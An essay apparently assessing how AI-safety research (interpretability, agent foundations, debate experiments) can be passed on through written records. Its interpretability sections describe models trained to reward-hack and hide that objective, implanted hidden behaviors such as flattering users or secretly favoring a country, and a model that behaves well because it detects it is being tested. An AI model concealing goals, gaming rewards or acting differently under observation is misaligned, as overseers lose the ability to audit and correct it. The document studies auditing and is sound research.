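Each dictionary entry, or latent, has a fixed direction d and a strength f, which is zero for most latents on any given token. Training reduces the error of the approximation while penalizing the number of latents in use. The researcher then reads the passages that activate a latent most strongly and guesses what it represents. A language model can do this reading, but the researcher still has to choose a measure of success. If 990 latents out of 1,000 each represent a rare word pair, while the other ten are uninterpretable, always active and contribute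 nearly all of the approximation, then interpretability averaged over latents is 99%, even though the SAE explains almost nothing.

### One investigation, from question to claim

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an unusually frank account of an investigation using two of these techniques. To test whether SAEs were useful in practice, they chose the task of detecting prompts in which the user wants something harmful. The prompts included jailbreaks, text that tricks a model into complying with a request it would normally refuse. The team expected a probe that used only a few SAE latents to work better on unfamiliar jailbreaks than an ordinary probe, because the SAE probe would have less chance to learn accidental patterns.

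The researchers took harmful requests from one public data set and harmless ones from another. They trained on 4,046 examples and set aside 3,850 from other sources, some with jailbreaks that the probes had not seen in training. They then looked at which latents best separated the harmful from the harmless training prompts. One of the best seemed to respond to question marks. The team checked the data and found that the harmless set contained questions, while the harmful prompts were all instructions. A probe could have scored well by detecting questions. The team removed this difference and several others in formatting before running the comparison.

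On unfamiliar examples, the ordinary probe had a better than 99.9% chance of ranking a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. A probe on a single latent could not fit even the training data. Probes on about 20 latents fitted the training data but did noticeably worse than the ordinary probe on unfamiliar examples. The team had predicted the opposite. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. Even an ordinary probe did worse on unfamiliar examples when it used the SAE's approximation of the activations, so the SAE was losing relevant information.

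The tools would have carried out good and bad choices equally well at every stage. These are the main decisions the researchers made, with the reasons they gave:

| Decision | What the team did | Could a stranger reuse the reason? |
|---|---|---|
| Which task to study | Detected harmful intent under new jailbreaks | Partly. The task had to be measurable and matter to other people, but also be one where SAEs seemed likely to do well |
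| Which jailbreaks to train on | Mixed several types, used weaker ones for training and avoided long ones | Yes |
| Where in the model to look | Used layer 20, and usually the strongest response anywhere in the prompt | Yes. They compared options and kept the most reliable |
| Which latents to read, and what to make of them | Read those that best separated the two data sets, then suspected the data | Only for the choice of latents |
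| Whether the comparison was fair to SAEs | Trained new ones on chat data after a disappointing result | No. They had a hunch about the cause |
| When to stop improving the SAEs | Stopped after several training variations made little difference | No |
| What to conclude | Gave SAEs a lower priority | No. They found it hard to say how much one result should count |

Two of the seven reasons are fully reusable. This count is not a proper score on the third measure, because nobody interviewed the team or tried the reasons out on an outsider. The account is also more candid than most. The team described it as a set of findings that they did not think suited a paper, so a more typical publication would probably omit several of these rows.

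### Research taste

Nanda calls the ability to make such decisions research taste. In *How I Think About My Research Process*, a 2025 sequence of posts, he uses the term more broadly than most people do. He includes choosing a problem, but also sensing which anomalies deserve a week of work and when an experiment will be inconclusive.

Nanda thinks research taste has four ingredients. Intuition is the quick feeling that a result is exciting or suspicious. A conceptual framework is explicit knowledge of how models work and what each technique can show, which lets a researcher explain or overrule an intuition. A strategic picture is knowing what the field needs and what people have already tried. Conviction keeps a researcher going through setbacks, although he warns that people generally become confident well before they are right.

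A good textbook could contain most of the conceptual framework. People could also write down the strategic picture, but it would go out of date quickly. Intuition seems hardest to archive.

Nanda compares acquiring taste to training a neural network, which starts out poor and needs many examples. A researcher usually finds out within days whether she designed an experiment well, but may wait months or years to learn whether a project was worth starting. If she gets feedback on an experiment every two working days and finishes a project every six months, she sees about 125 examples of experiment design a year but only two of project choice, so her choice of projects is likely to improve more slowly than her experiments.

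He still thinks that taste is mostly learned and that people can learn it faster. He mainly suggests finding a mentor, predicting the mentor's answer before asking each question, and studying the cases where the prediction was wrong. He also recommends keeping a log of decisions and reviewing them once their outcomes are known. Papers help less, since failed projects rarely get published and newcomers tend to assume that everything in a good paper was there for a reason.

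Nanda bases this account on his experience as a researcher and mentor, and he doesn't compare people who had mentors with people who did not. Even if he is right, the quickest method he describes requires a mentor, and there might be none left after the field had been dormant for a long time. Someone reviving interpretability alone would have to learn from the results of her own projects, which come slowly, and from a biased selection of papers. If anyone had kept a log of a mentor's past decisions, it might be a partial substitute.

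### The auditing game

In a 2025 experiment, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether interpretability researchers could find a language model's hidden objective. They had trained the model to pursue a kind of reward hacking, which means earning high scores in ways that developers do not intend, and to conceal this objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it.

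In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization, Nanda said that some of the teams could use an SAE and others could not. A team with an SAE won. Its one member in New York finished before its members on the Pacific coast started work, so the Pacific coast members formed a separate team, which did less well. If the two groups had the same tools, as seems likely, the difference came from the people or from luck.

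The result was encouraging for SAEs at first, but less so after Marks wrote that semantic search, which finds documents by meaning, had also worked well in the game. He concluded that understanding the training data without interpretability was easier than he and his colleagues had realized.

A game like this is hard to repeat because it takes skilled people who have not yet heard the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent. The researchers trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering the user or secretly favoring Russia's interests. They used four combinations of training methods for each behavior. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a model and use one additional tool. It ended each run with ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any guess described the hidden behavior.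 The researchers ran the agent 16 times for each pairing of model and tool.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone. Tools for inspecting the model's internals raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by three or four percentage points on models with stronger concealment training. SAEs made little difference overall, though in one case they raised the agent's success from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16.

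Several tools surfaced good evidence but did not help the agent, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. They suggest three reasons for it. Sometimes the agent did not use the tool. For example, in two thirds of the runs where it could have the model continue raw text with no chat format, it never did. Sometimes a tool distracted the agent. A method meant to make models more honest led them to admit to faults they did not have, and the agent followed the false leads. And sometimes the agent had the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One model had a habit of cheating on programming tests, and the SAE surfaced a latent for the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about code and puzzles.

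The researchers fixed the first problem by having another model write a varied set of prompts, run them all and give the agent the results. Three tools that had been no better than chat then succeeded in 51.6% to 58.0% of runs. The package contained some of the judgment that a skilled auditor would otherwise have had to supply, namely that it helps to try many different prompts. Packaging judgment in this way is the last of the four ways Collins describes for a craft to become routine. The step from evidence to the right hypothesis seems harder to package.

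These figures may not apply to people or to better agents. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap may narrow as agents become more capable. They also implanted every behavior by narrow training, which may leave clearer traces than a fault that arises on its own.

### Google DeepMind changes its mind about sparse autoencoders

In 2025, Smith and colleagues announced that their team would give basic SAE research a lower priority, for several reasons including the harmful-intent result. Other groups had also gotten poor results when they used SAEs to make models forget dangerous knowledge or to steer model behavior. The few clear successes seemed to involve rather contrived tasks. The team argued that it should have been easier to find uses for such a promising technique and that the field had probably invested too much in it, though they did not call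 SAEs useless.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion about probes in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* In their summary for other researchers, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they describe being repeatedly "initially tricked" by promising results that disappeared once they tried hard to find a strong, simple method for comparison. Software doesn't detect when a comparison is too weak. A researcher has to suspect it herself, which is difficult when she wants the technique to win, as they admit they did. The two studies are not independent, since Nanda and Rajamanoharan co-wrote both.

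Two experts, Marks and Nanda, disagreed about what the results meant, though neither disputed the measurements. Marks argued that even a perfect SAE might not have produced better probes, so the experiment did not test whether SAEs find a model's real concepts. He thought some of the failures counted against interpretability in general. Nanda replied that he had based his conclusion on many results together, and that a technique ought to be useful for tasks people care about. A newcomer working from the data and code would have no rule for settling this disagreement.

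In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Google DeepMind's team announced a wider change. It had given up trying to completely reverse engineer neural networks. It would now start from a safety problem, find a measurable task on today's models that stands in for it, and try the simplest methods first. The team's leading example was Anthropic's testing of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behavior because it could tell when it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers took the difference between the model's activations on one prompt about being tested and one about a real conversation, and subtracted it while the model ran. About 8% of the model's behavior then counted as misaligned, and SAEs did no better than this single subtraction.

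Nanda, in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from the same week, drew something like a rule from the experience. SAEs are good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but simple methods work better when a researcher already knows which concept she wants to detect or change. The team also recommends limiting an open-ended exploration to about two weeks before looking for an objective test. This advice puts a little taste into writing, although a reader still has to recognize a good test. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that it is nearly impossible to say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, so Newton and Darwin would have done badly under such a rule.

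The SAE software and the Gemma Scope files remained available throughout, but expert opinion of their value changed. Nanda says that his team learned little from the first half of 2024, which it spent improving how accurately SAEs reconstruct activations. If the field had stopped then, its archive would have contained a series of papers with steadily better scores, and someone reviving the agenda would have had good reason to continue that work. An archive can therefore preserve mistaken judgments, so it needs negative results as much as tools.

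### How interpretability code ages

The TransformerLens library shows how much work it takes to keep a tool usable. Until recently, someone had to rewrite every new kind of model inside the library before anyone could study it there, and the library fell behind the field. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) describes a new design that wraps the original model code and supports 48 model architectures.

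Moving old code to version 3 of TransformerLens can also change its results without raising an error. Earlier versions automatically rearranged a model's weights on loading, which kept its predictions the same but changed its internal values. Version 3 leaves the weights as they are. The migration guide includes a line to add if an analysis depends on the old arrangement. Anyone who switches to the new loading command without adding that line will get different activations.

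Most other old code still works through a compatibility layer that translates old names into new ones. But the maintainers intend to remove the old way of loading models in the next major version, and may remove the translations too. A notebook from 2023 might run today and fail in a few years, unless its owner keeps the old version of the library and its dependencies. She would also need to know which version she had used, because updates in the 1.x series sometimes broke compatibility, according to the TransformerLens notes for version 2.0.

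The upkeep of TransformerLens has depended on very few people. Bryce Meyer, who designed version 3, worked on the library full time with grant money. In an update on Manifund's *TransformerLens Bridge Funding* page, he wrote that this arrangement was secure only until the end of the year. When he had to step back, Jonah Larson took over as primary maintainer in February 2026. Larson had worked with Meyer in an earlier job, had followed the new design since summer 2025 and had been contributing since that fall. He describes Meyer as an invaluable resource in finishing the release. So even the maintenance of a public code library was handed over through personal contact. A successor who found the library abandoned would have had to work from the code without Meyer's help.

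Lucid, a library from when researchers mostly studied image models, is probably in worse condition. It relied on the first version of TensorFlow, Google's machine learning framework, and the second version changed how people write programs for it. A newcomer would probably have to rebuild an old software environment or translate the code to repeat the early work. A competent programmer might manage either in a few days, though, so it is too early to record Lucid as lost.

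### Filling in the scoring sheet

Interpretability needs at least two sheets, one for running the standard tools and one for judging what to study and what a result means.

There is some evidence that people can reproduce the first skill without personal contact. A TransformerLens user has published a partial replication of an Anthropic study of induction heads, components that help a model continue a pattern it has seen earlier in the text. The library's tutorials also walk learners through another well-known result. However, these are successes that people chose to publish, and there is no count of failed attempts. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026), which evaluates interpretability research by running its code, found that it was still common for code to fail to run and for results to be hard to reproduce. *Mechanist* (2026) gave AI agents only the central claims of 16 papers, so the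 agents had to design the experiments themselves. That is closer to a test of judgment, but the papers may have been in the agents' training data.

The field has grown from perhaps a handful of people around 2020 to potentially hundreds, according to 80,000 Hours. Shallow Review's *Other interpretability* page estimates 30 to 60 full-time equivalents for work that fits none of the review's other interpretability categories. Neither figure measures how many people could run a project without help.

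**Agenda:** mechanistic interpretability. **Date:** October 2026.

| Measure | Running the standard tools | Judging questions and results | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact-free reproduction | Some published successes, unknown number of failures | No clean test. Two teams agreed about SAEs but shared authors | Low |
| People who hold the skill | Potentially hundreds, but very few maintain TransformerLens | Unknown, presumably far fewer | Low |
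| Decisions with no stated rule | Probably few, since tutorials and guides cover the routine steps | Five of seven lacked a fully reusable reason in one investigation, with no test on outsiders | Low |
| Supervised time | No reliable figure. Feedback comes within minutes or days | No reliable figure. Feedback can take months or years | Low |
| Working materials | TransformerLens works and has a compatibility layer. Lucid probably needs repair | Does not apply, except that negative results are available to read | Medium for TransformerLens, low for the rest |

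The column on judgment is weak mainly because few tests have a known answer, but one such test would take little work to set up. Someone could give outside groups the public tools and the harmful-intent data from before the cleaning, with questions only on the harmless side. The score would be the share of groups that noticed the flaw before they reported a result. The groups would need to be unfamiliar with how Smith and colleagues found it.

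## Theorems and problem framings in agent foundations

Checking a result is much easier in agent foundations than in interpretability, since a proof is either valid or not. But researchers have to choose definitions before they can prove anything, and it is easy to prove things about a useless definition.

Much of the agenda's work came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. One of its best-known results, logical induction, is a good test of how much knowledge a paper can preserve.

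### Logical induction

The laws of probability require B to be at least as probable as A if A implies B. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If φ is true, every statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2, so a perfect reasoner must be as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2. Someone who has not calculated the digit cannot obey this rule. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) asked what it would be reasonable for such a person to believe.

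Their answer uses an imaginary stock market with a share in every mathematical statement. A share is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for a statement is the price at which she must both buy and sell its shares. Her beliefs are good enough if no trader running a reasonably fast program can make unlimited profits from her while risking only a limited amount.

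The formal version needs four ingredients:

- **Prices.** Pₙ(φ) is the price of φ on day n, between 0 and 1.
- **Proofs.** Dₙ is the finite set of statements that a theorem prover has established by day n.
- **Traders.** A trader is a program that decides each day how many shares to buy or sell. Its running time may grow only as a polynomial in n, such as n², and its trades Tₙ must vary continuously with the prices.
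- **Worlds.** A world W labels every statement true or false. On day n, the only worlds that count are those that agree with Dₙ and with the basic rules for "and", "or" and "not".

Let W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) be the value in world W of everything the trader has bought and sold by day n, including the cash paid and received. The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over every day n and every world that counts on that day, have a lower bound but no upper bound. A market is a logical inductor if no such trader exploits it.

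Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, a trader buys one share a day, and a proof appears on day 10. Before then the trader could lose at most $4.50, the price of nine shares. From day 10 every share is certain to be worth $1. By day 100 the trader has paid $50 for shares worth $100, and the profit keeps growing, so this market fails the test.

The main theorem is that a computer program can produce a market that passes, whichever theorem prover supplies the proofs. Very roughly, the program merges the traders into one, including more of them each day, and searches for prices at which the merged trader does not trade. Such prices might not exist if a small change in price could cause an abrupt change in trades. For example, if a sentence is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents, a trader could buy it below 50 cents and sell it at 50 cents or more, and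 so trade at every price. If the trader's response varied continuously with the price, there would have to be some price between those at which it buys and those at which it sells where it does neither.

A mathematician with no contacts in the field could check this paper's proofs, most of which are in an appendix of about 50 pages, and follow the short arguments that show why the definition works. For example, prices must eventually settle, because if a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could buy low, sell high and gain at least 20 cents every time. She could also change the definition, perhaps by allowing only faster traders, or work on the open questions at the end. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (2016), a post on a mathematics blog, explained the criterion in the same month the paper appeared.

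### What the paper leaves out

Garrabrant and colleagues do explain part of the paper's framing. They list 17 properties that people have wanted from a good reasoner about mathematics, because "it's not clear what would count as a satisfactory solution". No method can have all 17. For instance, no computable method can become certain of true generalizations as it sees more examples while also avoiding certainty without proof and staying even weakly consistent. The team gave up certainty from examples. Their algorithm has the first 12 properties, but it is far too slow to use and cannot choose which questions to work on.

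The finished list doesn't show how the team found a definition from which so many of the properties follow, but part of that story is in earlier papers and forum posts. A 2012 method by Abram Demski gave consistent probabilities after infinite time, but its probabilities before then could be absurd. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test* (2016), by Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, set a narrower goal, a test named after Benford's law, which predicts that about 30% of the numbers in many collections begin with the digit 1. To pass, a reasoner must learn to give about 30% probability to the claim that a number too large to compute begins with a 1.

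Scott Garrabrant, the first author of both papers, also described a dead end in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* (2015), an approach modeled on Solomonoff induction, a standard idealized method of prediction. It failed the Benford test, and he wrote it up only because he found the failure surprising and informative. He later recalled in *History of the Development of Logical Induction* that the first algorithm to pass the test while also being consistent in the limit had basically all the properties in the final paper. The team spent the next six months tidying the theory.

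Two fairly modest goals were enough, but a newcomer could not have worked out from the theorems that those were the two to combine. Even the history doesn't explain every step, and one reader commented that the idea of using a market seemed to come from nowhere.

These posts are codified knowledge, and an outsider who knows to look for them can still read them. An archive of only the agenda's formal papers would leave out most of the failed attempts.

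### Deconfusion

The paper also only briefly explains why anyone worried about AI should care about this problem. Nate Soares, who led MIRI at the time, gave a fuller explanation in *2018 Update* (Soares, 2018). He wrote that machine learning researchers did not use logical induction and were not supposed to. He was excited because it provided a sensible way, in principle, to assign probabilities to mathematical facts, which nobody had been able to write down a few years earlier.

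Soares calls this kind of progress deconfusion, which he describes as becoming able to think about a topic without "continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". At ten, he was confused about how eight plus infinity could still be infinity. By 20 he was not. He was no better a mathematician than Georg Cantor, who worked out the modern theory of infinite sets, but he had learned the concepts that later mathematicians had developed. Deconfusion of this kind passes easily from person to person once somebody has finished it, so the problem for a revival is work that stops halfway.

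He also apologized for his academic papers, which he said explained poorly what had confused him beforehand. He knew of no AI venue that would publish a paper whose main claim was that its authors were now slightly less confused. The results also tended to sound obvious once he had stated them.

### Embedded Agency

*Embedded Agency* (2019), by Demski and Garrabrant, is the most thorough attempt to write down the framing. It compares two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game. He is outside the game, affects it only through the controller, and can hold every possible version of it in his head. AIXI, an idealized agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, is a mathematical model of someone like Alexei. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, is made of the same materials, and has to reason about herself as part of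 it.

Demski and Garrabrant divide Emmy's difficulties into four overlapping problems:

1. Decision theory: what it means for her to choose, when her choice is itself a fact about the world.
2. Embedded world-models: how she can model a world that does not fit in her head.
3. Robust delegation: how she can trust a successor more intelligent than herself.
4. Subsystem alignment: how she can keep parts of herself from working against her.

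Logical induction belongs mainly to the second problem, because an agent smaller than the world cannot work out every consequence of what it knows. Readers of the theorem in 2017 did not yet have this explanation, although MIRI had published a research agenda in 2014.

The essay is strongest when it uses examples a reader can check. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that knows its own program can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and wants as much money as possible. It searches for a proof that taking the $5 pays more. If it finds one, it takes the $5; otherwise it takes the $10. One would expect it to find no such proof.

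Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0". Suppose P had a proof. The agent would find it and take the $5. The first half of P would then be true. The second half would be true as well, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So if P is provable, P is true, and the agent's logic is strong enough to prove that implication. Löb's theorem, a result from 1955, then applies:

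□(□P → P) → □P

If one can prove that □P implies P, where □ means "it is provable that", then P is provable. So a proof of P exists, and an agent that searches for long enough finds it and takes the $5.

A reader can learn from this example, without a teacher, why it is hard to reason about actions one will not take. It is harder to learn from the essay what would count as an answer. Demski and Garrabrant write that they feel they really understand how Alexei works and want to understand Emmy in the same way. A newcomer working alone would have trouble knowing whether she had reached that understanding.

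### Learning the framing from texts

Little evidence exists about people who learned the framing only by reading. Soares reported that he kept finding "deep misunderstandings" in people who had read some of MIRI's papers and tried to infer the motivation. But he was writing when *Embedded Agency* had only just appeared, and he would not have met readers who understood the papers and never contacted him. He was also defending a decision to do less explaining, which gave him a reason to think explanation was unproductive.

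Researchers in the field still rely on the essay. In the 2026 announcement *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen calls the essay the best way to understand most of the motivation for the team's work.

Work outside MIRI also offers one encouraging case. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) tried to formally state and prove the failures commonly attributed to AIXI when it is part of its own environment. To do this, they needed the informal claims to be clear enough to formalize. But the paper isn't a clean test of whether people can learn these ideas without personal contact, because nobody logged Wyeth and Hutter's conversations with other researchers, and Hutter presumably needed no help understanding AIXI.

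### Thomas Kwa's year at MIRI

The evidence about learning in person is much better. Kwa (2023), in *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience*, describes a year on a small team that Soares loosely mentored. The team started with three members, and three more joined later. Most had little research experience. Soares talked with them for about four hours a day during one week in every six, an average of a little over three hours a week. The team's main aim became understanding idealized forms of goal-directed thinking, and Kwa says the entire point was to absorb Soares's outlook.

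The work went slowly. Kwa once asked Soares which other projects he would approve of, and they came up with two. Kwa worked on them on and off for a few months before he learned that Soares had never been very excited about either. Soares often used analogies that the team found unhelpful, and he was so visibly distressed by their mistakes that they grew reluctant to disagree with him. Kwa would have preferred a short meeting every week.

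In his account, the method has two steps. A researcher first finds two conflicting intuitions, one that something is possible and one that it is impossible, then works through concrete cases and tries to prove theorems until the conflict goes away. Kwa became more competent at the second step, which he thought was close to ordinary research, but he never learned the first. The intuitions his teammates tried to share struck him as either dumb or inscrutable.

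Jeremy Gillen, who joined the team in May 2023 and later wrote the Resolution announcement, said he had learned more in six months than in any other part of his life. He found Kwa's complaint about the lack of concrete problems odd, because turning vague confusion into concrete problems was a large part of the skill they were there to learn. Peter Barnett placed himself between Kwa and Gillen. He was disappointed by the team's results, but thought he had gained a view of the alignment problem that nobody could really get from MIRI's publications alone. Another member said that someone can understand an informal problem well enough to work on it without being able to pass that understanding on.

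Barnett recalls that in about June 2023, nine months after the project began, the team finally understood what Soares wanted from them. Kwa, Gillen and Barnett all thought the project had achieved little on the alignment problem itself, though another member was still somewhat excited about a direction begun that June. The team wrote the dialogue without input from Soares, who replied in a comment afterwards. The nine months are only a rough guide because this was one team with an unusual mentor, and a better teacher might have been faster.

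### Other ways to pass on a framing

MIRI also worked with people for shorter periods. In 2018 it took six interns and 30 summer fellows, and it helped run four-and-a-half-day workshops for computer scientists. *Logical Induction* thanks 13 people by name for comments and discussions, along with attendees of the summer program and members of three local or online study groups. In its 2018 fundraising appeal, MIRI recommended a set of mathematical exercises by Garrabrant as a place to start building intuitions. The exercises are meant to give readers some practice without a teacher.

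Forum exchanges are useful because they preserve misunderstandings along with the corrections, while papers usually contain only the final answer. A comment thread may show where a competent reader went wrong.

MIRI partly avoided the need to teach the framing by hiring people who already had something like it. Soares said MIRI used to require an extremely close match in research taste but could relax this somewhat in 2018. He still expected MIRI's outlook to take months or years to "rub off" on a newcomer. Anyone who wanted to work on its most exciting projects had to be in Berkeley.

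### Withheld or unwritten

In November 2018 MIRI announced that most of its results would stay internal unless it explicitly decided to release them. Soares argued that an insight about alignment might also help people build more powerful AI, and that nobody could tell in advance which insights would. Researchers had also noticed that they thought more freely in closed meetings, where they did not have to worry about this. Explaining half-formed ideas took time, and he doubted that outsiders gained much from them. He expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks, including fewer collaborators, less feedback and more difficulty recruiting.

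He compared MIRI's notes to those of Michael Faraday, who recorded his intuitions about electromagnetism in hundreds of pages that most scientists could safely ignore until James Clerk Maxwell reduced them to a few equations. But Maxwell had to be able to read Faraday's notes to do this, so the comparison supports keeping an agenda's notes where a successor can find them if work on it stops.

The policy mainly affected a new line of work in which MIRI wrote software, much of it in Haskell, to look for more transparent foundations for optimization. Agent foundations stayed largely public. MIRI's *November 2018 Newsletter* (2018) announced the policy alongside several new posts on decision theory and related topics. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which MIRI was then calling "The Inner Alignment Problem", came out in 2019. Later public work included Cartesian frames, a mathematical way to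 draw the boundary between an agent and its world. The software project seems to have left no comparable public record.

Secrecy also affected work within Kwa's team. Soares did not tell the team most of his detailed models, because he thought they were too close to insights about capabilities. The team needed his approval to share what he did tell them outside the group. Because they were trying to learn his way of thinking, they could hardly tell which of their own ideas depended on his, and they became reluctant to share anything. The policy probably kept some harmless material out of the written record too.

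So an outsider may lack a piece of knowledge for quite different reasons:

| What is missing | Why | What would supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Soares's detailed models of thinking | He withheld them | A decision to release them, and time to write up whatever is only in his head |
| Results of the software project | MIRI withheld them | A decision to release them |
| What an author was confused about before proving a theorem | Nobody took the time, and no journal wanted it | An interview or a few pages from the author |
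| How to find a productive pair of conflicting intuitions | Kwa's team could not learn it reliably even in person | Possibly a long apprenticeship |

Only the last row is a good candidate for knowledge that nobody could write down, and even there the withheld models make it hard to tell. Kwa thought the team might have done better with full access to them. MIRI could test whether the knowledge can be written down by giving a new group all its internal notes but no mentor.

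### The number of people and the five measures

No census of agent foundations researchers seems to exist. MIRI has closed its team, and Gillen names five people on Resolution's: himself, Demski, Garrabrant, Sam Eisenstat and Kaarel Hänni. Garrabrant was the first author of *Logical Induction*, which thanks Demski and Eisenstat, so at least three of the five were already involved in the field a decade ago. Others work elsewhere, including Wyeth at the University of Waterloo. The field therefore has more than five people, but a single decision by Resolution could affect all five on its team at once.

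As with interpretability, one sheet would hide the main difference, so the table separates work on existing theorems from the framing.

**Agenda:** agent foundations. **Date:** October 2026.

| Measure | Checking and extending theorems | Holding the problem framing | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact-free reproduction | Should be high, since the proofs are in print. No count of attempts | No clean test. Wyeth and Hutter formalized one part, but Soares met many confused readers | Medium for theorems, low for framing |
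| People who hold the skill | Probably thousands of logicians and theoretical computer scientists | At least five on one team, with an unknown number elsewhere | Low |
| Decisions with no stated rule | Few when checking a proof, more when looking for one | No measured share. Kwa could describe how to examine a conflict of intuitions but not how to find one | Low |
| Supervised time | Perhaps none for a trained mathematician | About nine months before one team understood its mentor's aims, and longer to independence | Low |
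| Working materials | Papers are readable and have no software to maintain | Essays and forum posts are readable. MIRI's withheld work is not available | High for papers, medium for the rest |

### Hard to explain, or just unclear?

A framing might also be hard to pass on because it is vague or wrong. If so, losing it would matter little, and the right-hand column would measure confusion instead of knowledge.

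This view has some merit, since Soares himself wrote that MIRI was still confused about how to name the alignment problem precisely. People come to accept MIRI's outlook after months or years of contact, but this is weak evidence that the outlook is correct, because long contact can also spread a mistake. Soares acknowledged this when he invited readers to consider whether they might be "tricked by false-but-compelling ideas".

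Kwa describes an exercise on free will that shows how the framing can look to someone who doesn't share it. His team considered a driver who feels that he could have swerved off a cliff, although in a deterministic universe he could not have. The exercise was supposed to present an interesting conflict, but Kwa thought it was merely a confusion about the word "could". He also doubted that theory would get far without data. He notes that John von Neumann worked out from first principles that living things must pass on hereditary information digitally, but finding the structure of DNA took crystallography. One reader defended early conceptual work at length, and Kwa added a note that a comment had changed his mind about a similar example involving Einstein.

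Logical induction is the best evidence on the other side. Dissatisfaction with existing theories led to a definition that any mathematician can examine, so at least one of the agenda's vague problems was real. The five-and-ten problem is also clear, whether or not it is important. And one of Kwa's teammates came upon part of the framing while designing a simple agent whose goal would keep its meaning as the agent learned. Barnett pointed out that the agent could not plan to gather evidence. When they tried to fix this, they found that the agent had to model its own future planning, which gave them a reason to want some of MIRI's earlier work on self-trust and logical induction. They did not set out to find this, but it was not an independent rediscovery, because Soares was mentoring them.

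None of this shows that the framing leads to safer AI. A problem can be clear and solvable but irrelevant to alignment, and it is not yet clear from logical induction whether logical uncertainty is relevant. The charge of vagueness seems weakest for logical uncertainty and for reasoning about one's own actions, where a reader can work through the problem on paper. It is strongest for the skill of finding new confusions to resolve. The people who claim that skill have produced few results by which an outsider could judge it, and some of the material that might have helped is in MIRI's private files.

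## Experimental craft in debate and scalable oversight

Debate also began with a theorem. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems to argue against each other before a human judge. In the idealized version, a judge who can do only quick calculations can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. That includes many problems she could never check alone. But the theorem assumes that the debaters play perfectly and that the judge never misreads the question or falls for a confident tone. Only experiments can show whether debate helps real judges, and much of what experimenters know about running them is in appendices, footnotes and comment threads.

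### A human-judge study, step by step

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) gives an unusually full account of a study at New York University (NYU) in which people stood in for future AI systems as debaters. The study took nearly a year from the first pilots to the final results.

The experimenter first needs questions whose answers the debaters can know and the judge cannot guess. The NYU team took theirs from QuALITY, a public set of reading questions, and used only those about old science fiction stories. They kept a question if most people who had 45 seconds with the story got it wrong and everyone with unlimited time got it right. Anyone could repeat this filter, but it let some bad questions through. In three of the roughly 24 debates that judges got wrong, the question was faulty.

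Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, describe earlier experiments at OpenAI in 2019, which used short puzzles from the book *Thinking Physics*. A question about slinkies caused trouble because neither the debaters nor the experimenters could find a compelling explanation for the behavior shown in videos. Other questions looked fine until somebody tried to argue for the wrong answer and found a reasonable case for it, so it helps to write the dishonest argument before choosing the question.

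Next, the experimenter has to create an information gap between the debaters and the judge. At NYU the debaters read the whole story and the judge read none of it. A debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of exact quotation, which the software highlighted as genuine. An average debate revealed 3.5% of the story. Timing could also reveal which debater was dishonest, because dishonest debaters often took longer to write, so the software showed the judge neither speech until both were ready. Someone who copied the main rules but displayed each speech as it arrived would give her judges that clue, and her results would look better than they should.

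Recruiting judges is difficult because they must be careful thinkers who don't know the answer. The OpenAI team started with paid crowd workers, who rushed. It later gave candidates a short test and accepted those who answered all five critical reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong. The NYU team hired 12 undergraduates from the university's debate team, who took turns debating and judging with six of the researchers and a master's student. Skill varied a good deal, and the two best judges were right in all 36 of their debates.

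The NYU team also held regular feedback sessions about debates that had gone wrong, and published some of the resulting advice. They advised judges to ask for specific quotations to be extended, by line number, not to believe a debater just for engaging with them, and to hide their frustration. A newcomer can follow the advice about quotations just by reading it. Learning not to believe a debater just for engaging probably takes practice, because the same list includes advice for dishonest debaters to act compliant when a judge becomes suspicious.

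The team based its rules for turns mostly on pilots. When the judge could not ask questions, debaters repeated themselves and often stopped too early, so the team let her comment in every round and decide when to end the debate. Both debaters wrote their opening statements at the same time, then took turns, which made the argument easier to follow. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) instead had both sides write simultaneously in every round, because earlier evidence suggested that taking turns favors the second speaker. Both choices have sensible reasons, so a newcomer would still have to decide which problem mattered more for her study.

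At NYU, the judge's score depended on p, the probability she finally gave to the correct answer, and t, the number of times she had chosen to continue:

score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

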